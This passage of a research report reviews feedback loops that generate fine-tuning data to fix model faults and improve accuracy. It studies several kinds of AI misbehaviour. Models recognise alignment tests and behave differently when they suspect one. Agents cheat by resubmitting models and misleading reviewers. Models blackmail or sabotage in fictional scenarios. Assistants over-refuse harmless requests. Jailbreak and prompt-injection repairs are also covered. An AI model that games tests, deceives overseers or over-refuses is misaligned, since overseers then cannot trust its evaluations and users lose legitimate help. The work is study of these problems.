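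The harder problem is over-refusal on requests that resemble neither half of the validation set. Suppose a customer tells the assistant that her surname is Smyth, not Smith. After several rounds of training to stand up to users, the assistant might politely insist on Smith. This could happen even if every training example is correct, including those in which a user rightly corrects a fact about geography, because none of them shows a user who is the authority on the matter.

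*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar spread from one setting to another, but of misbehaviour instead of over-refusal. Four models fine-tuned on well-behaved examples from a research setting all behaved substantially worse in a setting that called for privacy. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when these outnumbered the fine-tuning examples four to one. This is not very surprising, because general data preserve a model's behaviour only on prompts that resemble them.

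More general data may therefore not help in Ms Smyth's case. Examples that contrast the two settings seem more promising, such as a pair that uses the same wording about a capital city and about the customer's own name. To find out which settings need such examples, the company can keep a fixed set of 300 ordinary requests unrelated to its failure categories. If the assistant becomes unhelpful on 12 of them (4%) instead of 3 (1%), reading those 12 will probably show where its new behavior has spread.

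### Learning to recognise tests

All the company's validation conversations follow one pattern: a factual question, an answer and an objection. After several rounds of training on similar examples, the assistant may stick to its answer only when a conversation fits that pattern. A small model can learn to respond to this pattern without recognizing it as a test. Larger models also reason explicitly about whether someone is testing them, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

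At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, for example when a model in a role-play about falsified records wonders how a grader will score its reply. They examined a stage in the training of o3, a reasoning model, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities and had not yet given it any safety training. Over this stage, the share of alignment tests that the model remarked were alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained none. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise in metagaming, because in one test metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

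Alignment training did not reliably remove the habit. The table compares the model late in the capability training with the version that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
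| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model stopped metagaming or only that it stopped writing it down.

These results come from reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever the grader favours, so they may overstate the risk for a loop based on SFT. But the paper also describes a process much like the loop, in which developers catch misbehaviour in real use, turn it into tests and improve the model against them. This process would leave unchanged a model that misbehaves only when it is not being observed.

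Filtering the training data may not prevent a model from becoming more aware that it is being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that showed this awareness, but it still rose during a short training run. He worries that any method might make the awareness less visible without reducing its influence on the model's behaviour.

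A model that suspects it is being tested will probably behave better. Hobbhahn cites evidence for this, including an experiment in which removing such suspicions from a model's reasoning led to more covert misbehaviour. But *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment draws on this study, and Infobae's news report on the post, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases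 and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, according to Infobae. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. This is only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and its pairing of tests with real situations is approximate.

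A test also harms the loop if it makes the model look worse than it is. The data writer receives failures that would rarely happen in real use and writes examples to fix them, which may well add to over-refusal.

If the model mentions tests much more often on validation questions than in real conversations, that is a warning sign. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer who uses a judge to compare the two rates. They were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developer considered these remarks potentially useful, so a high rate isn't always a fault.

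More realistic questions reduce signs of test awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), traditional alignment tests produced these signs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real traffic. When a new model continued real conversations, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real use. This works best for plain chat. For agents, a language model has to simulate the responses of software tools, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. More capable models are also better at spotting such flaws, so a test that seems realistic to one generation may not seem realistic to the next.

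In some of their runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any candidate that showed more awareness of tests than the original model. This limit is sensible, but over dozens of candidates it may favour models that recognise tests without mentioning them. The company therefore also needs to compare how the model behaves in tests and in real use. It could replay 200 real conversations in which the user was wrong, after removing personal details. Suppose the final candidate gives in to 12% of these users but 4% of those in the validation set. The real conversations might be harder, so the company should run the original assistant on both sets too. If the original gave in about equally often on both, the training has reduced this behaviour more in the company's tests than in real use.

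## Evidence on safety

The company wants to know whether loops like its own have made real models safer, and whether a fixed dataset would have done as well. The closest published match to its project is A3, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026.

### A3

A3 starts from one example of bad behaviour, consisting of a query and its answer. A language model describes why the query produced the behaviour, and this description becomes the first failure category. In each of ten iterations, an agent reviews the results for earlier categories and proposes an average of five or six new ones. Bloom, a tool for building evaluations, writes harmful queries for each new category, and A3 makes a harmless version of each query by replacing the harmful element. With 20 queries of each kind per category, this produces 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries and as many harmless ones.

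Training comes afterwards and takes thirty rounds. In each round, a second agent reads the results of all earlier rounds and chooses a weight for every failure category, the share of general data, and settings such as the learning rate. It writes no new examples. A3 therefore bases its examples on the original model's errors and adjusts only their weights in response to the retrained models' errors. The experiment can't show whether writing new examples after each round would have helped more.

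Zhang and colleagues repaired three faults in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, one at a time. For sycophancy, they used conversations much like the company's. For political neutrality, the model had to present opposing views on political topics without taking a side, but answer factual questions without hedging. The third fault was vulnerability to "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple tricks in one harmful request. The harmless counterparts to these jailbreaks followed similar patterns but asked for something safe.

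The repaired models failed much less often than the original on all three. For sycophancy, the safety failure rate on the categories reserved for the final test was 5.3%, narrowly missing the goal of less than 5%, and the over-refusal rate was 1.1%. When an agent instead chose 20 examples to put in the prompt and did no training, the rates were 35% and 2.3%. The final test used a tenth of the data, which is only about 110 harmful queries, so the true failure rate of the repaired model could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

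Zhang and colleagues also report that A3 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on its targeted tests. This result is less impressive because they had trained only their own model on this family of questions.

The comparisons with fixed datasets matter more to the company. One set of baselines used random mixes of A3's own examples, with 10% to 90% harmful queries, and settings that the researchers had tuned by hand. A3 did better, which suggests that the thirty rounds contributed something beyond the examples themselves. But A3 had thirty attempts and the random mixes had five, so some of A3's lead on the validation set is probably luck from choosing the best of more candidates.

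For jailbreaks, the baseline was the one-off pipeline that trained on corrected answers to the most troublesome tenth of the prompts. Bloom wrote these prompts without feedback from earlier results. On the validation set, the model had a safety failure rate of 19% and an over-refusal rate of 8.3%. On the reserved categories, the rates were 12.7% and 0.9%. Both safety failure rates were above the 5% goal.

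The validation questions put this baseline at a disadvantage because they come from the same categories as A3's training questions, whereas the baseline's training prompts came from a separate run of Bloom. The reserved categories are a fairer test, and the baseline did better on them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of adaptive generation and reweighting, both of which Zhang and colleagues credit for A3's lead. A run that combined Bloom's unguided prompts with thirty rounds of reweighting would separate them, but the paper doesn't report one.

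"Refining Fine-Tuning Data with an LLM Judge in the Loop" also tests an older public dataset designed to reduce sycophancy. With A3's best settings, this dataset led to an even higher safety failure rate on both sets of questions and made the model worse on an outside sycophancy benchmark. This is weak evidence against fixed datasets in general, because a dataset that suited a different model may need different settings.

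Other researchers' benchmarks are a better test of whether A3's repairs carry over beyond its own questions. The sycophancy rate on SycophancyEval fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Both changes are about ten times the reported margins of error, and scores on two tests of academic knowledge hardly changed. The repairs clearly carried over, but only in part. They closed 45% of the gap to a perfect score on political neutrality and removed 38% of the sycophancy on SycophancyEval, whereas a developer who had looked only at the 5.3% rate would have thought the sycophancy almost gone.

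Claude Sonnet 4 judged both the validation answers and the answers on the reserved categories, so any type of fault it misses would go undetected in both. Zhang and colleagues name no separate judge for the outside benchmarks and give no over-refusal rates for them. They also report no outside benchmark for jailbreaks and no test of whether fixing one fault made another worse.

### Two earlier experiments

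Two older projects test parts of the method separately. *Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the data without looking at the target model's errors. A language model keeps a running list of the dangers the dataset covers and identifies one that is missing, and a generator then writes requests about it. The generator wrote 10,000 requests with this advice and, for comparison, 10,000 without it. On CatQA, a set of harmful questions, the advised data raised the share of safe answers by an average of 51.6 percentage points across three models, and the unadvised data raised it by 41.5. On BeaverTails, a second set, the gains were 31.3 and 26.7 points.

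Attending to gaps in the dataset therefore helped even without feedback from trained models. The only judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Wang and colleagues tested academic knowledge but not over-refusal, even though a model that refused every request would have got a perfect safety score.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, trained an attacker model and a target model against each other. The attacker wrote harmful requests, the target answered them, and the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled each answer safe or unsafe. They then used DPO to make the attacker more likely to write requests that got unsafe answers and the target more likely to give safe ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

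| Safety training of the target | SEAS test set | BeaverTails | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 24.9% | 20.4% |
| Two rounds of SFT | 32.9% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Two rounds of DPO | 11.0% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 7.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| One pass of DPO on the data from all three rounds | 26.8% | 16.6% | 11.3% |

In the last two rows, training in stages did much better than a single pass over the same data, which is a concern for a company that retrains its original model on all the accumulated data. The single pass might have done worse because DPO learns from pairs of the model's own answers, and the later pairs came from models that had already improved. The starting model might learn little from answers it would rarely give. An SFT loop that imitates answers from a separate data writer may not have this problem.

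Wrong refusals of harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark, as judged by GPT-4, did not increase significantly. For the safety results, Diao and colleagues name no classifier other than the one that selected the training data, so that classifier probably also judged the answers to the new questions in the two outside test sets.

### Automated researchers and ten kinds of failure

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues let agents choose the training method as well as the data. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on one kind of failure at a time in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten kinds were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

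The agents proposed 1,601 methods. They knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that measured each failure, but saw only the scores, not the test questions. They were not allowed to train on text written by themselves or any larger model, so 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy. These figures come from the benchmarks the agents used to guide their search. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark from the agents. For sycophancy, this was a dataset in which users push a false premise over several messages. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark in all ten cases, which would be very unlikely if the methods worked only on the benchmarks the agents could see.

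The researchers then used the secret benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen ones with Petri. In a Petri audit, one language model invents a situation, talks to the target model and tries to draw out the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits and graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audits changed both the format and the questions, but Claude models still did the research, the auditing and the grading.

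The improvement in the audits varied a lot. For prompt injection, the average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where 1 is the best possible score. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the distance to 1, although the same method had closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audit as the winner, and better benchmark scores from that point upwards brought no measurable gain in the audits.

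Methods also carried over much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to work against. One example was the prompt-injection team, whose method helped so little on other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 models in total, with each team working against a different benchmark. The median agent's best model closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tried each team's winner on three other refusal tests, its average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

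The company has one validation set from one source, so it is in much the same position as these teams. It should add questions from other sources before the loop starts, preferably in other formats, and require a candidate to improve on all of them.

Chen and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. A few attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported method. The Claude models relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so they could have missed agents that cheated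 without writing about it.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker than the headline results suggest. Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas each agent result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Scoring by geometric mean adds to this disadvantage, because a person without feedback can't tell which benchmark is keeping an idea's score at zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

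On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% comes from the agents' best methods, while the 20% is an average over six human proposals. Anthropic also states that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues do not treat these results as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

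### When agents can change only the data

Most of the results above are not evidence for the company's loop, because the agents could replace SFT with DPO or alter the model's internal activity directly. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with a 2-billion-parameter model, under different restrictions, to find out how much the data contributed.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
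|---|---|
| SFT with public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT with any permitted data, plus training towards a frozen copy's answers | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

With SFT alone, even the agents' best dataset achieved very little on average by this measure, but the gains were uneven. SFT with any permitted data closed 37.0% of the gap on a benchmark in which the model gives feedback, 1.1% on another benchmark of social sycophancy and, judging by the total, only about 2% on the remaining one, in which the user states a wrong belief. A3's 38% improvement on SycophancyEval is measured by a single overall rate, so it might be just as uneven.

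The result doesn't establish what the company can expect, because the company's data writer may be a much stronger model than its assistant, while Chen and colleagues' agents had no help from a stronger model. Each restricted search was also run only once, and nobody tested the winners on the secret benchmark or in audits.

An experiment with a much larger model was far more encouraging. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to train. The early version had received some supervised training on alignment-related data, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. Of Chen and colleagues' runs, this one is the most like the company's loop.

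In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. According to Anthropic, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The other runs also suggest that datasets can be small. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and for most failures the better methods did not use more data than the worse ones.

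The 65% comes from Petri audits covering ten kinds of failure, and the same kind of audit had guided the search. Chen and colleagues report no test of the winner with another judge or format. Picking the winner from more than 50 candidates probably also made its score look better than it should, so the true difference from the released model may be more than seven points. The researchers rejected candidates that refused more harmless requests or showed more awareness of being tested. They did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

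Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison seems to be based on the number of training examples, which leaves out the work of creating and auditing the losing solutions. The production procedure also has to prepare the model for far more than these ten audits.

Changing the data worked much better here than in the sycophancy test, possibly because the models differed in ability. The early Opus 4.8 may already have been able to behave well in most of the audited situations, so the data only had to bring out that behavior, while a 2-billion-parameter model may lack the ability. The two experiments also used different tests and formulas, which may explain some of the difference. Repeating the restricted search on models of several sizes, with the same audit each time, would show how much size matters.

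### Restoring refusals in Gemma 4 12B

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger open models and rejected candidates mainly for over-refusal, which was a factor in 69 of 73 rejections for the 32-billion-parameter model and 84 of 90 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Over-refusal also spoiled the result of an otherwise successful loop that Skye and Eam described on the forum LessWrong in November 2026.

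One experiment started from a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. GPT 6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model working as an agent, had 12 hours and one graphics processor to restore that tendency. The agent wrote example conversations and trained each candidate model from the same starting weights.

In one of these conversations, the user asks for a message telling a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant declines and explains why, then writes an honest update when the user asks for one. The example thus trains the model both to refuse the dishonest request and to help with the honest one. The selected candidate trained on 1,098 different conversations, some repeated to bring the total to 3,230.

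GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, graded each answer three times. The table gives its judgments on the held-out set, including those for Google's official version.

| | Official version | Refusals removed | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

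The loop almost eliminated harmful help, leaving less of it than in the official version. But the candidate exceeded Skye and Eam's five-point limit on over-refusal, and it refused about three times as many harmless requests as the official version. It still beat the official version on their combined score, 93.3 to 79.5, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the failure.

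The 663 judgments cover only 221 questions. If one of those questions truly drew a harmful answer, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The validation and held-out questions came from the same two benchmarks and had the same format, and the same judge graded both. The data writer and the judge also came from the same developer, so preference leakage is possible.

Skye and Eam excluded biological and medical questions, and they report no general capability test or results on other benchmarks. They also did not compare the loop with a single batch of examples, so the experiment shows that an agent can make this kind of repair in a day, but not that it needed dozens of rounds. Since the original Gemma already refused most harmful requests, restoring that behaviour may have been easier than teaching it to a model that never had it.

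### Examples that resemble the test and examples that give reasons

A data writer that works from validation failures will tend to write examples that resemble the validation questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a better approach for broad faults. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it acted as an agent and could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

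The researchers first generated situations similar to those in the test and used an LLM judge to remove transcripts in which the model misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to consider the role of AI agents carefully and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the best version of that set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

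The judge could not distinguish the two sets because it checked only whether the model had avoided the bad action. The company's judge has the same limitation if it passes any reply that still names Canberra. The company should use stricter criteria for training examples than for validation answers. A good training example might explain that a professor's word doesn't change where Parliament sits, while a validation answer can pass without an explanation.

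Kutasov and colleagues got a similar improvement by training on conversations quite different from the test. In these, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, so the assistant doesn't face the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

Most of this effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for it. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The rewriting probably improved other things besides the reasons, so the experiment can't show that reasons alone made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

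The model trained on the advice data did best overall in an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, which served as a check in a different format. Training on situations close to the original test had lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in this wider assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data.

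These experiments compared fixed datasets that researchers revised between runs, so they don't test an automatic loop. They mainly used two sizes of Claude model, and the original test covers only three kinds of misconduct. The results don't contradict A3, whose training examples resembled its validation questions but still improved performance on outside benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single jailbreak, but warn against it when the test is a proxy for a much broader problem.

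Giving in to a mistaken user probably falls somewhere between the two. The company can find out by training on three datasets of equal size. In the first, the replies keep the right answer. In the second, they also give the reasons. In the third, users ask how to deal with a colleague who cites an authority for a false claim. If the third does as well as the others on the closed validation questions, the company should prefer it, because those questions would still differ from the training data and a good score on them would mean more.

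## Evidence on accuracy

Developers also use the loop to make models more accurate at tasks such as mathematics or calling software tools. Almost any sensible training data will do that for a small model, so testing whether it helps to change the data in response to errors requires a comparison with a static dataset of the same size, written by the same model and used with the same training compute. Otherwise, a larger dataset, a better model writing the data or a longer training run may explain the gain.

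Compute can mean the final training run or the whole search. In the earlier example of ten rounds with fresh starts, the last candidate trained on 4,000 examples, but the whole loop processed 33,000. With the same total compute, the company could train eight candidates on static datasets of 4,000 examples and keep the best. A loop may therefore beat a single static candidate only because it had more attempts.

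None of the studies in the table meets every condition. Two of them are recent. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed number of hours to train a model on any data they could find or write. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, describes a loop behind one of its products.

| Study | Alternative to the loop's data | Same size? | Same writer? | Same compute? | Loop against alternative |
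|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Examples written without seeing errors | Roughly | Yes | Same steps per round | Average gain of 4.6 points against 1.1 |
| *LoopTool* | Original examples only | No | Yes | Yes | Alternative levelled off, then declined |
| Peng and colleagues | Random deletion of as many examples | Yes | Nothing written | Almost | 62.95% against 62.74% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5,000 fixed examples | No | No | Not stated | 68.2% against 55.7% |
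| Shopify | Merging the same sources without judges | Not stated | Same sources | Not stated | 0.798 against 0.762 |

### What a writer gains from seeing the errors

Khan and colleagues (2024) came closest to a fair test. In each environment, GPT-4o wrote the examples, and a small target model trained on them by SFT for a fixed number of steps. In the first environment, GPT-4o received a list of the target model's errors. In the second, it received the errors sorted by skill, after a language model had identified the skills the questions required. In the third, the skills formed a tree, and for each skill the agent could add subskills or change the number of examples for each subskill.

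For comparison, Khan and colleagues withheld the feedback, either by giving GPT-4o random training questions instead of errors or by having the agent choose between its two actions at random. The table gives accuracy on questions about pictures (GQA), mathematics (MATH) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| What guided the data | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.18% | 15.78% | 16.50% |
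| Random training questions | 43.48% | 19.78% | 16.50% |
| List of errors | 47.90% | 23.44% | 18.91% |
| Errors sorted by skill | 48.18% | 19.48% | 18.25% |
| Skill tree, random actions | 49.53% | 17.15% | 16.50% |
| Skill tree, actions based on results | 49.76% | 18.90% | 17.75% |

On all three tasks, accuracy was 2.4 to 4.4 points higher with the list of errors than with random questions. Sorting the errors by skill removed this advantage on MATH. On GQA, the skill tree raised accuracy by more than five points even when the agent acted at random, and using results from the target model added only 0.2 points. Covering many skills can apparently provide much of the benefit of error feedback, at least on some tasks. The versions may also differ somewhat in the amount of data, because Khan and colleagues report the best round of each.

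On MnMs, a test of tool use, the share of correct plans rose from 37.3% to 62.1% without feedback and to 72.0% with the list of errors, so most of the gain came from having relevant examples. Feedback mattered more on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about pictures, where the average over four measures rose by 3.8 points without feedback and by 16.4 points with the list of errors.

The choice of model to write the examples mattered as much as the feedback. When GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, wrote them from the list of errors, the average gain on the first three tasks was 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 when GPT-4o wrote them without seeing any errors. If a study introduces feedback and a stronger writer together, readers can't tell which of them helped.

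Better diagnosis may also raise accuracy. On GQA, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 53.0% when skills labelled by people replaced the inferred ones. On MATH, skills inferred from the test questions gave an accuracy of 19.52%. The paper lists the score with ordinary inferred skills as 18.25% in one table and 19.48% in another, so the improvement was either 1.3 points or almost nothing. In the skill-tree environment, training on MATH helped most with common skills and those of medium difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest topics barely improved, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote poor questions on them or the questions were too hard for the target model to learn from.

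Liu and colleagues offer a smaller piece of evidence in favour of feedback. Their agents can generate data by "Rewrite", which turns existing questions into new ones without using the target model's errors, or by "Correction", which tests the latest model on a separate set of questions and writes correct solutions to those it got wrong. On HumanEval, the model scored 52.4% with the first data recipe, 55.5% with a recipe that included Rewrite data, and 62.2% with one that added Correction data. The last gain was 11 of 164 problems. It comes from a single run in which the mixture of data also changed, so it suggests that the errors were useful but doesn't show how useful.

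LLM2LLM points the same way, since writing all its new examples in one step gave lower accuracy than writing them round by round.

### When a static dataset runs out

A static dataset may do worse simply because the model has already learned what it can from it. This likely explains part of the result in *LoopTool*, which trained Qwen3-8B to call software tools, starting with about 28,000 synthetic examples. It used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, with a reward of 1 if the model's call matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Each round continued from the previous round's model.

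After each round, the model answered its training questions again. Whenever its call differed from the label, Qwen3-32B compared the two, and the verdict determined what happened to the example:

| Verdict | Action |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong | Keep the example for the next round |
| The label is wrong | Replace the label with the model's call |
| Both are right | Keep the example only if the model was unsure of its answer |
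| Both are wrong | Discard the example |

In one example, the user asked how the euro had moved against the dollar. The label reversed the two currencies, but the model had them in the right order, so the model's call replaced the label. The judge only has to choose between two existing calls, which is usually easier than writing a correct one.

Qwen3-32B then wrote four new examples for each error and each corrected label. It received the available tools, the conversation, the right call, the wrong call and a short explanation of the mistake. The new examples had to be about as complex as the original but involve a different situation. A set of rules and a language model checked them. Every round used 18,304 examples. By the fourth round, 45% of these were new hard cases and only 8% were original examples that the model had not yet trained on.

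On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, accuracy was 71.2%, 73.0%, 74.3% and 74.9% after the four rounds. Qwen3-8B had scored 66.3% before training, so 4.9 points of the 8.6-point gain came from the first round, before the loop had corrected or added any data. The final model beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 69.3%, so on a narrow task a target model can outperform the model that wrote its training data. Feedback helped a smaller model less. The second round added 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 0.7 for one with 0.6 billion, possibly because reinforcement learning can reward only the correct calls that the model itself produces.

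The static version trained for the same number of steps on only the original examples. It improved much less, levelled off by the second round and declined after the third. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and to a growing mismatch between the fixed data and the changing model. The amounts of data support overfitting as an explanation. Four rounds with two passes each come to about 146,000 training examples, counting repeats, so the static model saw each original example about five times, while the loop added about 22,800 new ones. Adding 22,800 examples written without looking at any errors might also have prevented the decline, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

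The researchers ran two tests with datasets of equal size. In the third round, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 73.4% when they replaced the new hard cases with repeats of the original errors, and to 73.3% when they instead used examples that the model had answered correctly but with low confidence. New variations on an error therefore seem to improve accuracy more than repeats of the error, but the tests don't show that they improve it more than new examples on any topic would.

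Liu and colleagues tested their agents on GSM8K against a baseline that used a fixed set of 5,000 examples from the benchmark's official training set and tuned only the training settings. The baseline reached 55.7% accuracy with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.8% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 68.2% and 87.6% for the agents. But the agents could also use other public datasets and generate more examples. Their lead shows the value of choosing and adding data, but error feedback may have contributed little to it.

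### Correcting labels and deleting examples

Correcting labels was the most valuable part of *LoopTool*. Without it, accuracy rose only 0.1 points in the second round, to 71.3%, and reached 72.6% after the third instead of 74.3%. When a wrong label is left uncorrected, the model isn't rewarded for a right answer, and the data writer then bases new examples on the supposed error.

If BFCL's 4,951 questions were a simple random sample, each of these scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The loss of 1.7 points in both rounds is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.6-point gain in the fourth round could be. Iterative label refinement also replaced doubtful answers with the model's own, and it too helped most when the original labels were poor.

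Deleting examples is a cheaper way to clean a dataset, but its benefits are easy to overestimate. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads both text and images, in 34 rounds. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 63.0%. More than two-thirds of that rise came from MMBench, where accuracy went from 55.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on the two benchmarks that test mathematics and university-level knowledge. Peng and colleagues used the same five benchmarks to guide the search and to calculate the final scores, with no separate held-out set.

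Training on a good selection of the data gave much higher accuracy than training on the full pool. The candidate selection from round 29, with 141,000 examples, scored 62.95%, while all 497,000 examples gave 60.10% despite about three times as many training steps. The 62.95% is probably somewhat inflated because the best of many candidates was chosen on the same questions, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

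The last deletion before that candidate is a better test of the judge. A language model flagged examples whose answers the image didn't appear to support, and removing 9,967 flagged examples raised the average from 62.46% to 62.95%. Peng and colleagues then removed the same number at random in three separate trials, keeping dataset size and training steps almost equal, and got 62.93%, 62.87% and 62.42%. On average, random deletion produced over half of the apparent gain, and the remaining 0.21 points are less than the typical difference between random deletions. The comparison therefore shows no clear advantage for the judge's choices.

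In another attempt, a language model rated 82.6% of 192,000 mathematics examples as low quality, largely because their answers were short (about 20 characters on average), although many of these benchmarks require short answers. When Peng and colleagues removed the lowest-rated group, average accuracy fell by 0.64 points.

Shopify gives an example of label correction in a deployed product. Its assistant, Sidekick, turns merchants' plain-English requests into database queries that select groups of customers. The production logs contained only successful queries, so the fine-tuned model had no examples of requests it should decline. Shopify doesn't record customers' occupations, but when a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model wrote a query anyway. The query returned nobody, so the merchant could easily conclude that no customers were doctors.

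Shopify first added about 600 ordinary requests and 602 refusals that human annotators had labelled. Similar requests then appeared in the human-labelled data and the production data with opposite labels. To resolve the conflicts, the company gave four language models some of the human-labelled examples and had each judge the production data. A label could change only if all four agreed on the decision and gave consistent reasons. Each judge agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time. If their errors were independent and there were only two labels, all four would agree on the right one for 66% of requests and on the wrong one for 1 in 10,000. Real judges share many mistakes, so the second figure is too optimistic, but the first shows that requiring unanimity can leave many requests without a decision.

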